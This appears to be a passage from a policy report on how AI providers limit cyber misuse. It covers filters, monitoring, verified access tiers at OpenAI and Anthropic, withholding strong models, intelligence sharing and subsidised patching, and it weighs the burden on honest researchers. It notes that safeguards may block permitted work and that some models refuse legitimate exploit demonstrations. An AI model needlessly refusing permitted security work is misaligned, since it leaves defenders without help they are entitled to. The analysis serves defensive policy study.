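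Providers can block fewer honest users by basing their response to a request on how often honest people make it. Guru and colleagues write that, on its most capable models, Anthropic blocks some activities outright, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. For riskier requests that defenders also make, it directs people to a verification programme.

### Monitoring and bans

Monitoring can catch an attacker whose requests each look innocent, because investigators see the pattern across them. Anthropic is developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps of an attack and change course by themselves, according to Guru and colleagues. Monitoring matters most for skilled groups and organised fraud, which filters handle badly.

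Staff time limits how much of this a provider can do. Linked accounts help with fraud, since one investigation may close 300 of them.

Investigation also has a benefit that the formula leaves out. A ban may just send a spy to another model, but the investigator may learn which organisations the spy has already broken into. Those organisations can then change their passwords and remove the intruder, whichever model the spy uses next. In the worked example, this benefit could easily exceed the filter's 1,630-unit advantage.

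Customers pay for monitoring with some of their privacy, because a provider can't review conversations it has deleted.

### Identity checks and trusted access

Trusted access requires people to prove who they are before they get help with riskier work, instead of taking their word that they have permission to test a system. OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. By April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company was focusing less on what models could do and more on who could use them. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

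OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how three levels of access differed in May. The ordinary model refused to demonstrate an attack on a published flaw and offered safer help, such as a tool for finding vulnerable software. The version for vetted defenders wrote the demonstration but wouldn't run it against a live system. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, would do that.

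In August, OpenAI replaced these levels with Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for people who develop attacks in authorised research. Since September, individual members have needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes an account much harder to steal.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, which it introduced in October.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
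|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming suspected flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

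Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion and attacks that knock services offline. It normally keeps members' data to monitor for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. It works with the US government to review every new application for the top tier.

These checks should stop nearly all casual users and many criminals, because they would have to show identity documents to a company that may report them. The checks are weaker against a state, which can set up a real security firm, hire qualified testers and wait a year. An attacker can also steal a member's account, so both companies require strong login protection. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop letting members of the lowest tier use ordinary access keys, which thieves can copy.

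### What the checks cost honest researchers

An established company can meet Anthropic's requirements fairly easily. A small testing firm that lacks the usual industry credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services and recent evidence of its work. An independent researcher, however skilled, can't get beyond the lowest tier and may have to provide a live selfie as well as a passport.

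Some groups are at a disadvantage for reasons they can't change. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an organisation's legal environment and whether someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. These are sensible precautions against spies, but they will also exclude honest researchers in countries that Anthropic distrusts, and those researchers may be the only people looking after local software.

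Researchers without access to the restricted models are at a large disadvantage when those models are much better. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said it had finished work in less than a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. The quotation comes from OpenAI's own announcement, so the result is hardly typical. But an unapproved researcher who loses even a few days on each flaw will find fewer of them, and attackers may find the rest. Approval doesn't fully solve the problem, since Anthropic warns members that its safeguards may still block permitted work.

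Providers could measure this burden by reporting how many honest applicants they reject and how long each waits. They could also report how many approved accounts turn out to belong to attackers. If that number were close to zero while thousands of researchers were waiting, the checks would probably be too strict.

### Holding back the strongest models

A provider can also keep its strongest model from the public while defenders use it to find and fix flaws. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a group of large technology companies and roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Fortune (2026).

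Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Fixing flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of only 97 fixes, about 6%, according to figures Coopersmith quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). Many of the reports were recent, so the final share will be higher. But open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

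Outsiders have questioned the results. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. After five months, the security company VulnCheck found that the entries in Anthropic's public ledger didn't add up to the 421 fixes Anthropic claimed, though VulnCheck still considered the tools very valuable. These criticisms are good reasons to want better records, but they don't cast much doubt on whether the model finds real flaws.

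OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI released the model on 5 November to a small number of approved customers because of the danger of misuse. The model wrote working attacks for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). It also found 81 new flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after OpenAI reported them. A well-staffed software maker can evidently make much better use of a head start than a volunteer can.

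Withholding a model stops more kinds of attacker than any other defence a provider has, since even a perfect jailbreak is useless without access. But this protection doesn't last, and OpenAI argues that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long. Anthropic has already widened access to its Mythos models, which people who passed its checks could use on ordinary paid plans by October.

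The value of delaying attackers' access to a model depends on how many flaws defenders fix in the meantime. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 flaws and attackers get an equally good model six months later. If defenders have fixed 900 by then, the delay has prevented a lot of harm. But if they have fixed only 100, attackers can still find the other 900, and spending more on patches would help more than finding another 1,000 flaws.

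### Sharing intelligence

Providers can tell each other, governments and likely victims about the attackers they catch. Anthropic shares technical traces and findings with partners in government and industry, according to Guru and colleagues. Sharing can stop a banned gang from opening an account with another provider, but it helps little with casual users, who aren't worth tracking between companies.

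Sharing therefore makes other defences more valuable. If it cut displacement among skilled actors from 90% to 70% in the worked example, investigation would prevent 12,590 units instead of 6,590, well above the filter's total. Sharing wouldn't affect attackers who run open-weight models, although their victims could still use the traces to detect them.

Sharing bans between providers also spreads mistakes. If providers share 10,000 identifiers and 2% are wrong, 200 innocent people could lose access to several services at once. Providers should check the evidence before copying another company's ban, and give people a way to appeal.

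### Hardening likely victims

Attackers can't get round a victim's own defences by switching models, but they can switch victims, as the FortiGate operator did.

Herley's argument suggests that finding victims stops being easy once almost all potential targets are protected. If one town in ten protects its computers, attackers will choose among the other nine. If 99 in 100 do, an attacker has to try about 100 towns to find a weak one, and the search may cost more than it earns. Widespread protection can therefore keep even some unprotected towns safe. Cheap AI agents weaken this effect by making the search cheaper.

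Both leading providers now subsidise this work. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, non-profits and others. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for making open-source software safer. The companies are giving away their own products, so their real costs are probably lower than these figures, and some recipients may become paying customers. The subsidies will do the most good if they also pay for people to install fixes because, as OpenAI points out, reporting a flaw does not by itself protect anyone.

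Better software does much less to protect victims of romance scams. Banks could delay large payments to new recipients, and social networks could remove fake profiles and altered images faster. Czybik and colleagues also recommend reducing the personal information that people can find from an email address, which would make personalised phishing less convincing. Herley suggests wasting criminals' time with decoys, such as fake bank accounts that look worth robbing.

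### How each view would spend the money

People who think AI has closed the gap between amateurs and experts would put most of their effort into refusals, classifiers and identity checks for powerful coding agents, since amateurs depend most on the model. They would also harden neglected systems, because those are the systems amateurs have broken into so far.

Those who think AI has changed little for low-skill criminals would keep the basic filters, which seem to be part of the reason beginners have struggled. But they would see little point in hindering honest programmers with much stricter ones. They would hire fraud investigators, work with banks and restrict tools that make sexual images of real people, because AI already helps people with little skill commit fraud and make these images.

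Someone who plans for the most damaging attackers would put more effort into holding back the strongest models, investigating skilled groups and protecting the ministries, power companies and software that those groups attack. They would accept many false alarms in biology, where one successful attack could be catastrophic, but should accept fewer for ordinary hacking help that a skilled group could easily get elsewhere.

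Under all three views, a provider should keep a cheap filter against obvious misuse, because it stops many people. It should also fund patches and second login steps, which work against amateurs and slow down spies, and share evidence about organised groups. The views differ mainly on what to fund next. If a provider had money for ten more people, one view would have them reduce wrongful refusals, another would have them close scam networks, and the third would have them track a foreign intelligence service.
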